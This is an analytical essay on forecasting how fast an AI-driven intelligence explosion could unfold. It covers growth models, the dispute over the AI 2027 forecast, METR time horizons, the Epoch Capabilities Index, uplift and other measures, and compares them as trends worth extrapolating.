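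Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into the growth equation. The simpler equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and so separates efficiency (how much work AI does per unit of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

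If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks and has unlimited compute to run on, total research output can rise by a factor of at most:

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. When σ is 0.5, automating half the tasks raises output at most 4-fold, automating 90% at most 100-fold, and automating 99% at most 10,000-fold. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the remaining ones, so each of those gets more labor. The limit on output is low while people still do much of the work, then rises steeply.

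A weak link therefore slows the loop without necessarily stopping it. The outcome depends on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and σ at 0.5, progress can keep accelerating if each doubling of software quality removes more than about a quarter of the tasks that still need people. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though full automation never arrives, but efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other. The argument would fail if there were even one task that AI never learned to do, unless people could do without that task.

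AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose running cost comes from two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the cost, making one free only doubles overall efficiency. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", which would look like the start of an explosion until the other process accounted for most of the cost. AI might even improve faster and faster at everything needed to improve algorithms without getting much better at other work. Automated checking makes progress quick in programming and mathematics, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond. Such an acceleration might hardly show up in measures of takeoff based on economic output.

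### The time it takes to retrain

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A better training method can't help find the next one until someone has used it to train a model. In the accelerating case above, if the first doubling takes six months, the eleventh takes about three and later ones take less. From then on, a developer who retrained every three months would need each model to be more than twice as good as the last to match the growth the equation predicts.

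Developers can work around retraining delays by improving an existing model after its main training run, or by using efficiency gains to reach the same ability with a shorter run. But a shorter run gives up some of the ability that a longer one could have added, and nobody knows how far models can improve without retraining. Retraining time seems unlikely to prevent a takeoff lasting a few years, but it is a more serious objection to one lasting days, which would have to rely almost entirely on changes that take effect without a long training run.

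### An accelerating loop can be slow

I. J. Good left out all of these numbers when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues stress that even full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI adds to the research effort. Acceleration doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. *r* determines whether each doubling is quicker than the last, but the initial speed depends on how much research effort automation adds.

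That addition could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An AI system used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, though Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. It also assumes that AI able to match expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than existing systems.

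Suppose software has been doubling in quality every six months, and full automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 100. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes about 16 times as fast. Even if *r* is only 0.8, so that the loop is already slowing down, software doubles about 14 times in the first year, compared with two on the old trend. With *r* at 1.2 but no initial jump, it doubles barely more than twice, so takeoff is far slower even though the loop is speeding up.

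Christiano's argument for gradual progress most directly challenges the assumption of a sudden hundredfold jump in labour, since gradual automation would spread the same increase over years. Scarce compute would also weaken the jump's effect. If *r* stays at 0.8 and labour still increases a hundredfold, but experiments matter as much as labour and the stock of chips is fixed, the first year would produce about four doublings at σ = 1 instead of 14. At σ = 0.5 it would produce slightly fewer than two, a little slower than progress before automation, when developers were still adding chips.

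## The case that neither method yet supports a forecast

Some critics conclude that nobody can yet forecast takeoff speed by either method. They think there is too little trend data to single out one curve, and that the causal models rest on too many guesses. Several poorly measured quantities, such as how well extra labour can replace scarce chips, can greatly change a forecast. People often confuse the critics' view with a prediction that takeoff will be slow, and some of the critics do so themselves.

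### A curve that nearly fixed the date

The most detailed case for this view comes from a dispute over *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of the authors had a median estimate of 2027, but they called the date plausible and supported it with simulations. A computational physicist who writes as titotal then checked the code behind one part of the forecast, the arrival of a "superhuman coder" that could do an AI researcher's job at thirty times the speed and a thirtieth of the cost.

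The simpler of the simulations took METR's time horizon at the 80% standard, which stood at 15 minutes, and extended it until it reached a length that the forecasters equated with superhuman coding. Nikola Jurkovic set that length at a month and a half of human work, and Eli Lifland set it at ten years. Each gave about 40% probability to steady exponential growth and about 40% to a superexponential curve, on which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together take:

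4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts.

| Starting horizon | Target | Months needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months of work | 206 | 45 |
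| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 234 | 45 |

*A month of work is 167 hours and a year is 2,000.*

Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is sixty billion times shorter, delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years on the steady curve. On the superexponential curve, the delay is 15 months with Jurkovic's target and eight with Lifland's. When a reader entered 15 nanoseconds into the published code, which also drew on the slower curves, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Choosing the superexponential curve therefore nearly determines the date, and the measured horizon, which is the empirical part of the forecast, hardly matters.

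A curve that runs to infinity can still be a fair approximation over a short stretch, and the simulation stopped at the target. But the 10% still needs good evidence, and titotal found little. Every run used exactly 10%, with no allowance for error. One argument for it was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. If so, the older models were ready earlier than their release dates suggest, and the true growth was slower than it looked. Another was the authors' impression that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two, which nobody had measured. METR had also found a doubling time of about three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, compared with seven over the longer record, but a one-off boost or a switch to a faster, steady trend would look the same.

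The simulation separately sped up research as AI improved, so even the "steady" curve accelerated. titotal ran the speedup formula back in time and calculated that it made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

The forecasters preferred a more complicated simulation, which started from the date when AI would match the best human score on a set of research-engineering tasks. They fitted a curve to past scores to estimate that date, but the code used dates they had entered themselves. Lifland said the fit had informed those dates.

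The difficulty goes beyond one model. METR's data at the time consisted of eleven points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. A forecaster's reason for preferring one curve therefore has to come from outside the data.

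Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed to drop the argument about release dates and to correct parts of the write-up. Lifland also accepted that a graph the group had shared widely did not show the simulation's actual runs. A revised version, already online when the critique appeared, let the 10% vary and moved Lifland's estimates back by about two years. It also raised the chance of superexponential growth at some stage to about 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, called their forecast the best in the world, and challenged critics to produce a better one. The group has since built a different model, the AI Futures Model.

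Their challenge doesn't answer the criticism, since the best available model may still be too poor to act on. The criticism means that the simulations added little to what their authors already believed, but it doesn't make an early date unlikely.

### Precise arithmetic on rough guesses

Forethought faced a similar objection in 2025, when it published a model of how much progress would come from a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Its main inputs included *r* and the distance between the first AI able to automate research and the limits of what software can achieve. The modellers estimated a range for each main input and ran the calculation many times.

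One critic complained that the amount of statistical detail in the paper made its result look far better supported than it was. The size of the explosion depends largely on the distance to the limits, and the critic saw no evidence about that distance in the paper. Casual readers who were told that the paper would forecast "exactly how big" the explosion might be would assume that it contained such evidence.

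One of the modellers replied that writing the guesses down as equations lets other people see the reasoning, replace any number they disagree with and check the effect. The modeller also thought the estimates were somewhat informative. For example, *r* may well be below 1 already, in which case the explosion would soon die down. Ten years' worth of progress would also require software to become about ten billion times more efficient, and many technologies have never improved by nearly that much. Forethought removed the word "exactly" and added warnings about guesswork. An earlier draft had contained more warnings, but reviewers had called them excessive.

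The dispute over *AI 2027* supports the modellers here. titotal could find the problem with the superexponential curve only because the forecasters had published their code, and nobody can check a hunch that way. The dispute also supports the critic, because almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks and very few of them can have read the code.

Explicit guesses are still guesses, and their errors multiply. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In their baseline model, progress in algorithms accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if:

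*s* + *a* × *b* > 1

Here *s* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, *a* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and *b* is the effect of capability on discovery. Suppose *s* is 0.5, and researchers know only that *a* and *b* each lie between 0.5 and 1. The total, *s* + *ab*, then lies between 0.75 and 1.5. That twofold uncertainty in *a* and *b* is small for this field, but it leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. Running the calculation ten thousand times describes the uncertainty more fully but can't reduce it.

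### Looking for the loop in the data

A sceptic can set aside the argument about inputs and ask whether the feedback is already visible. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

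The economist Noah Smith (2026) summarises the reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Data from OpenAI show AI automating only short parts of the research process. Each gain in AI ability should speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

Diminishing returns can't settle the question alone, because the condition *r* > 1 already allows for them. The size of the shortfall matters more, and it is much less certain than "five to ten times" implies. Naam credits the model by Cunningham and colleagues for his chart of the loop's strength, but they put the threshold far closer. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate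 from engineers' reports of their own uplift that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with a fourfold gain at 15%.

On those figures, the return would have to rise by about two-thirds. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate rough, but they see ample evidence that the return has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two estimates from September 2026 that draw on the same model disagree by a factor of at least three about how far away the threshold is. This disagreement is stronger evidence against confident forecasts than either estimate is for a slow takeoff.

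Evidence against the claim that nothing had accelerated also appeared within weeks. Smith quotes METR's guess, from its assessment of Anthropic, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration there. If METR is right, the speed-up was under way inside one company while Naam was writing, and outsiders could not see it. The lack of a visible effect is weak evidence when the most informative data are private. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a later comparison of benchmark task lengths with real work at OpenAI and Google, Naam (2026) calls it irresponsible of Anthropic to have made METR redact its most compelling evidence.

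A loop that is weak today could also strengthen quickly. Smith cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI to improve similarly at AI research, because there too it can check results and practise thousands of times. Measurements of AI's mathematical research in 2023 would have given little hint of the 2026 result.

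Others expect friction to keep the loop weak. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that adding agents and computing power will bring more loss and repetition. The growth equation already includes some of this friction through λ. If λ were 0.3 instead of 0.6, a hundredfold increase in researchers would multiply progress by about four instead of about 16. The prediction is a causal argument, like the one it opposes, and needs the same kind of measurement.

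### Limits outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect the speed of adoption to determine how fast AI changes the economy, because a new model has an effect only after companies have built products around it, staff have reorganised their work and regulators have allowed the riskier uses. Developers also learn from failures in real use, and running more copies of the AI can't give them all of that experience sooner. When METR found in November 2026 that models did worse on work requiring judgement than on coding, Kapoor was not surprised, and called for much more research on such open-ended tasks (Newsroom America).

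This argument is strong for impact takeoff speed but weaker for capabilities, because much of AI research happens inside a few companies that can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. AI might therefore become far more capable well before world output showed much effect. Adoption could still matter within research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies might keep employing people in jobs that AI could do, because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it.

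### What a refusal to forecast leaves in place

A government that declines to forecast takeoff speed still has to decide whether to prepare for a fast one. If it does nothing, it acts as though a fast takeoff were too unlikely to matter.

titotal's alternative was to choose plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and to avoid any that would backfire if a forecast turned out to be wrong. Lifland largely agreed, but replied that nobody can follow this advice without at least a vague idea of how likely the various outcomes are. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion, would prevent $50 billion of damage in a fast takeoff and has no other use. It is worth buying if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 2%. Someone who can say only that the probability lies between 5% and 40% should buy it, and has no need of a better model. Someone whose range runs from 0.1% to 40% gets no answer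 from the calculation, and so will decide on the basis of some assumption that the range leaves out.

Without a forecast, people usually assume that change will be slow. This assumption has some support, since electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. But those cases mostly concern adoption, and neither technology could take over the research that improved it. Expecting slow change is also a form of trend extrapolation, though people rarely specify the data series or starting date. It is open to the same objection as other extrapolations, that a trend produced by human researchers may not continue once AI takes over their work.

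Critics of forecasting make such assumptions too. titotal argued that nobody could model AI's future well, but then expressed confidence that a "software-only singularity" would not work, without offering a model to support that claim. Naam is more cautious, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), separates predictions about the direction of AI from predictions about its speed and scale. The arguments in this dispute are mostly about speed, and they give little reason to doubt that AI will take over more of AI research.

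Waiting for clearer evidence uses up warning time, and the measurements may not get clearer. Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most: how fast algorithms are improving inside AI companies, how those companies divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They think companies could feasibly publish these figures.

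## Which measured quantity to extrapolate

AI companies have started to publish some of these figures, so forecasters have to decide which ones to extrapolate. That choice can determine the forecast before anyone fits a curve. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the length of task the best models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that trend continues, AI will take on year-long projects by mid-2028. A forecaster who instead extrapolated world output, which was growing by about 3% a year, would see no sign of anything unusual.

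### Compute and effective compute

Training compute is the easiest quantity to define, because an arithmetic operation in 2026 is the same as one in 2012. It also has no maximum value. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in leading training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. But the measure leaves out better methods, so a software intelligence explosion would not register at all if training compute stayed flat throughout, as it could.

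Totals also don't show how companies use their chips. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems, and over the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models of that class fell by 59%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed.

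Effective compute includes improvements in methods, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers infer them from how much compute an older method would need to match a newer one. If a 2023 method needs ten times the compute of a 2025 method to reach the same score, software has become ten times better by that test. The result may differ on other tests. If the old method couldn't reach the score with any amount of compute, the comparison gives no number.

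Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year. Davidson's takeoff covers a 10,000-fold increase, which takes eight years at his rough rate of tenfold every two years. At thirteenfold a year, the same increase takes 3.6 years, before counting any extra feedback from AI.

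### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks: 66 that take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning problems that they counted as eight hours each. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate.

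Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A system with a ten-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 94% of 24-minute tasks and 99% of three-minute tasks. The 99% figure comes only from the assumed curve. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

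The final step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days).

### Three task sets and several doubling times

After moving to a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 earlier models, and the new figures mostly fell within the old error ranges (METR, 2026). On the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete work that takes a person about a working week, according to Faisal.

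The doubling time has shortened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, and found a doubling time of about 70 days.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from one-week to one-year tasks |
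|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 3.2 years |
| METR's tasks, 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold | 2.1 years |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.7 years |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | 70 days | 37-fold | 1.1 years |

*A week of work is 40 hours and a year is 2,000.*

The SWE-bench figure may be so short because its task lengths are estimates for maintainers who already know the code. These estimates may understate how long an outside contractor would need for the easier problems, which would make early models look worse than they were and later progress look faster.

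In 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a simple extension of their trend would reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If task length is a working week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month around the middle of 2027.

### Uncertain levels and a steadier slope

Any single horizon estimate is very imprecise. Cotra puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On the 207-day trend, the two ends of that interval are about two years of progress apart. The older task set had few very long tasks, and the human times for them were often guesses. Opus 4.6 could also do most of the set. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is beyond the data, and adding or removing a few tasks changes the estimate of that length a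 lot.

The slope of the time-horizon trend is less uncertain than its level. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but an error that doubles every horizon leaves the slope unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

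An error that grows with task length is more serious. If METR's human times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true times for 16-hour tasks, a model series that appears to go from one hour to 16 has really gone from one to eight. That is three doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time is a third longer than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause an error of this kind. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 (METR's note). This matters less over the whole record, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

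### Equal ratios of time are not equal steps in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI based on which of 26 AI systems had solved it. They then allowed the relationship between difficulty and human time to follow a flexible curve.

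The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. On tasks left out of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted success better than METR's approach on all twelve scores used.

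Their correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell in or near the flat stretch. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. The bigger problem for forecasting is that the tasks stop at 30 hours, and longer ones may not follow the same line. If difficulty barely rises between week-long and year-long tasks, a small gain in ability could let AI complete tasks across the whole range, but if it rises steeply, horizons could stall while models kept improving. Extending the doubling trend to year-long projects assumes that neither will happen.

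Human time may also predict AI success poorly outside software. According to METR's note, horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Even within software, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, though price should reflect the hours an engineer needs.

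### One history on two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not depend on how long tasks take humans, which makes it broader but, as Nguyen and Fithian observe, harder to interpret. Nobody knows in advance what a gain of ten points will let a model do. Epoch AI also has to add new benchmarks as models master the old ones, so the mix of benchmarks in the index changes over time.

ECI can rise in a straight line while time horizons rise exponentially, and both can describe the same progress. In each method, the chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability and the difficulty of the task. METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time. If the two scales agree about which tasks are hard, then:

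log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × ECI

A fixed gain in points therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. If *b* is 0.2, every five points doubles it.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Hours gained that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 hour | |
| 1 | 140 | 4 hours | 3 |
| 2 | 150 | 16 hours | 12 |
| 3 | 160 | 64 hours | 48 |

*Invented figures, to show how the two scales relate.*

Using METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability directly, rescaled to fit METR's chart, and the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. So METR's exponential trend in horizons is also a steady rise in ability.

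Neither scale is the true one. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the units, because stretching the scale changes the gaps without changing the models' order. For example, if a benchmark's tasks range from seconds to days and each is longer than the last by the same factor, steady progress through the list will appear as exponential growth in task length.

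"Acceleration" is therefore ambiguous. Progress measured in hours accelerates even when the doubling time is constant. Progress on the index accelerates only if the yearly gain in points rises. METR used this stricter sense when it found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The size of the speed-up also depends on the choice of trend line. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores, whose trend is 29 points a year. The data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

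Research output is the useful scale for takeoff. If each ECI point raises research productivity by 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a steady gain of ten points a year would multiply productivity by 2.4 every year. Linear growth in ECI is therefore no evidence that the effects of AI will grow linearly.

### Test scores and work inside the companies

Benchmarks can also mislead because test designers choose tasks that a program can score. OpenAI has instead studied the requests its own researchers make. It used an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would take a person and to judge success where the outcome was clear. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose across several task lengths, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

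By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that success varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

In November 2026, Naam compared figures of this kind from OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based forecasts. He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and compared them with the length of real research tasks that the companies' agents complete successfully 80% of the time. For matching models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He estimated that the best model on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times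 Google's (about nine minutes). Naam adds that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

One of the critics' three replies was that ECI might be the wrong measure to convert. At the 50% level, METR's November result can be used instead of a conversion. A working week is ten to twenty times as long as the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half the time. By this rough comparison, the gap is still large, though smaller than Naam's.

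Another reply was that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies. That could explain part of the comparison with the best model on 1 September, but not the factors of 33 and 41, which compare the same models on benchmarks and at work.

The third reply, that some real tasks are impossible, is the most damaging. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that don't exist, or for a fix to a fault that lies elsewhere. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's fitted curve, that alone makes the measured 80% horizon five times shorter. If 20% are impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any realistic length. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Its agents' 50% horizon seems to be around 15 times their 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. The agents must therefore fail at many short requests for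 reasons other than length.

Kwa and colleagues had found another reason to expect a gap. On problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI performance matched the level predicted from the contractors' times. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long OpenAI's own staff would need, adjusting for this difference would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about two to seven.

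These corrections are guesses about OpenAI's data, but they could account for most of the difference in level. They don't explain why the gap would widen, and widening matters more for takeoff because a constant gap leaves the growth rate unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks but improved on them about as fast as on less messy ones. Naam's evidence for a widening gap covers only four months, in which METR's trend implies little more than one doubling. Researchers were also giving their agents harder work during 2026, which could have held down success rates even as the agents improved.

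I think Naam's comparison is strong evidence that a 27-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean AI can replace 27 hours of a researcher's work, but weak evidence about how fast AI is improving.

### Uplift and the activity of agents

Uplift comes closest to what a takeoff forecast needs, but a time horizon doesn't convert into it directly. According to METR's note, the conversion requires data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the rest by hand. Suppose a researcher gives an eight-hour task to an AI with an eight-hour horizon, which succeeds half the time. The researcher spends an hour instructing the AI and checking its work, and does the task by hand if it fails. The average time is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours, for an uplift of 1.6. If the horizon doubles, success rises to about 64%, the average falls to 3.8 hours and uplift rises to 2.1, an increase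 of only 30%. Even a perfect AI can't raise uplift above eight while the hour of instruction and checking remains.

Uplift also has no long record to extrapolate from. Most figures come from asking staff, who have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. Anthropic's informal figure of twelve is a single data point.

Activity is easier to count than research progress. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents worked fewer hours than its human researchers. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one the humans worked. Extending that growth for a year would give an enormous number, but it would only forecast how long agents run. OpenAI warns that the figures easiest to collect, such as the amount of code written, have an uncertain link to research progress. Its researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had more compute to run them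 on.

### Revenue and world output

Revenue is useful to extrapolate because customers pay for what they find useful, regardless of benchmark scores. OpenAI's reported annualised revenue roughly tripled each year, from about $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. But revenue also depends on prices and competition. If a company halves its price and customers buy twice as much, its revenue stays the same even though its AI does twice the work.

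Revenue also excludes AI companies' use of their own models for research, which is the use that matters most for takeoff. By August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. A company that reserved its best model for its own research could have flat sales during a very fast takeoff.

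World output, the measure in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, responds much too slowly to AI progress to serve as a warning. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth this year and its contribution doubles every year. It would add 0.8 points in the fourth year and 1.6 in the fifth. Growth often varies by about a point for ordinary reasons, so AI's contribution would be hard to detect for the first three years. Spending on data centres also counts as output, even if the AI they run isn't useful.

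### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, but it can't fall to 1 because text is never fully predictable.

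Perplexity appeals to forecasters because it changes smoothly and needs no human timing or marking. Two companies can compare results only if they use the same text and account for how each model splits it into tokens. A company could also lower its perplexity by training on text that closely resembles the test. More importantly, perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a forecaster who extended the perplexity curve would miss those gains.

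### Choosing a measure

A data series is worth extrapolating towards takeoff if its definition stays the same, its scores can still rise, and it has a known link to research output.

| Measure | Recent growth | Stable definition | Room to rise | Link to research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4- to 5-fold a year (2024 estimate) | Yes | Yes | Leaves out better methods |
| Effective compute | About 13-fold a year (2024 estimates) | Depends on the test | Yes | Closer, but indirect |
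| ECI | 29 points a year (Anthropic's version) | Benchmarks change | Needs new benchmarks | Roughly 9% per point |
| Time horizon | 10-fold a year | Task sets change | Limited by the longest tasks | Indirect |
| Uplift | No regular series | No | Yes | Direct for labour |
| Company revenue | About 3-fold a year (OpenAI, to 2025) | Yes | Yes, for now | Weak |
| World output | About 3% a year | Yes | Yes | Very weak |
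| Perplexity | No common series | If the text is fixed | Limited by unpredictable text | Weak |

No measure passes all three tests. ECI and the logarithm of time horizon are the best available for forecasting what models will be able to do next year, and a forecaster can check whether the two agree. Forecasters should not extrapolate either one through takeoff without separate evidence about uplift.

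A fixed sample of real research tasks, each with timed human attempts, would come closer to passing. It would measure whether AI can do the work that the feedback loop depends on, and its designers could remove the impossible requests. But timing three people on each of a hundred month-long tasks would take about 50,000 hours of skilled work, or 25 years for one person, and AI might master the tasks before the people had finished.

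## Why extrapolating a trend can predict a fast takeoff

A quantity that grows tenfold a year can change too fast for people to keep track of, and forecasters can predict this by extending the trend, without modeling its causes. Forecasters often associate extrapolation with a slow takeoff and causal reasoning with a fast one. This is largely because of who took which side in the early debates, and even there the association was loose, since Hanson extrapolated past growth to an economy that doubles within weeks. Extrapolation predicts a slow takeoff only if the quantity grows slowly, its growth rate stays the same, and its effects are proportional to its size.

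### A steep line across the human range

METR's older tasks could measure time horizons of up to about 16 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. At the rate METR found in November 2026, one doubling every 3.6 months, AI time horizons would grow from 16 hours to a working year in 25 months. At the 207-day doubling time in Kwa and colleagues' original data, this would take almost four years. Both projections are straight lines on a logarithmic chart and assume no jump or added feedback.

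Differences between people are also small on this scale. On problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff, so an AI's horizon on those problems is 5 to 18 times shorter when measured in staff time than in contractor time. At the current rate, AI horizons grow by that factor in 8 to 15 months.

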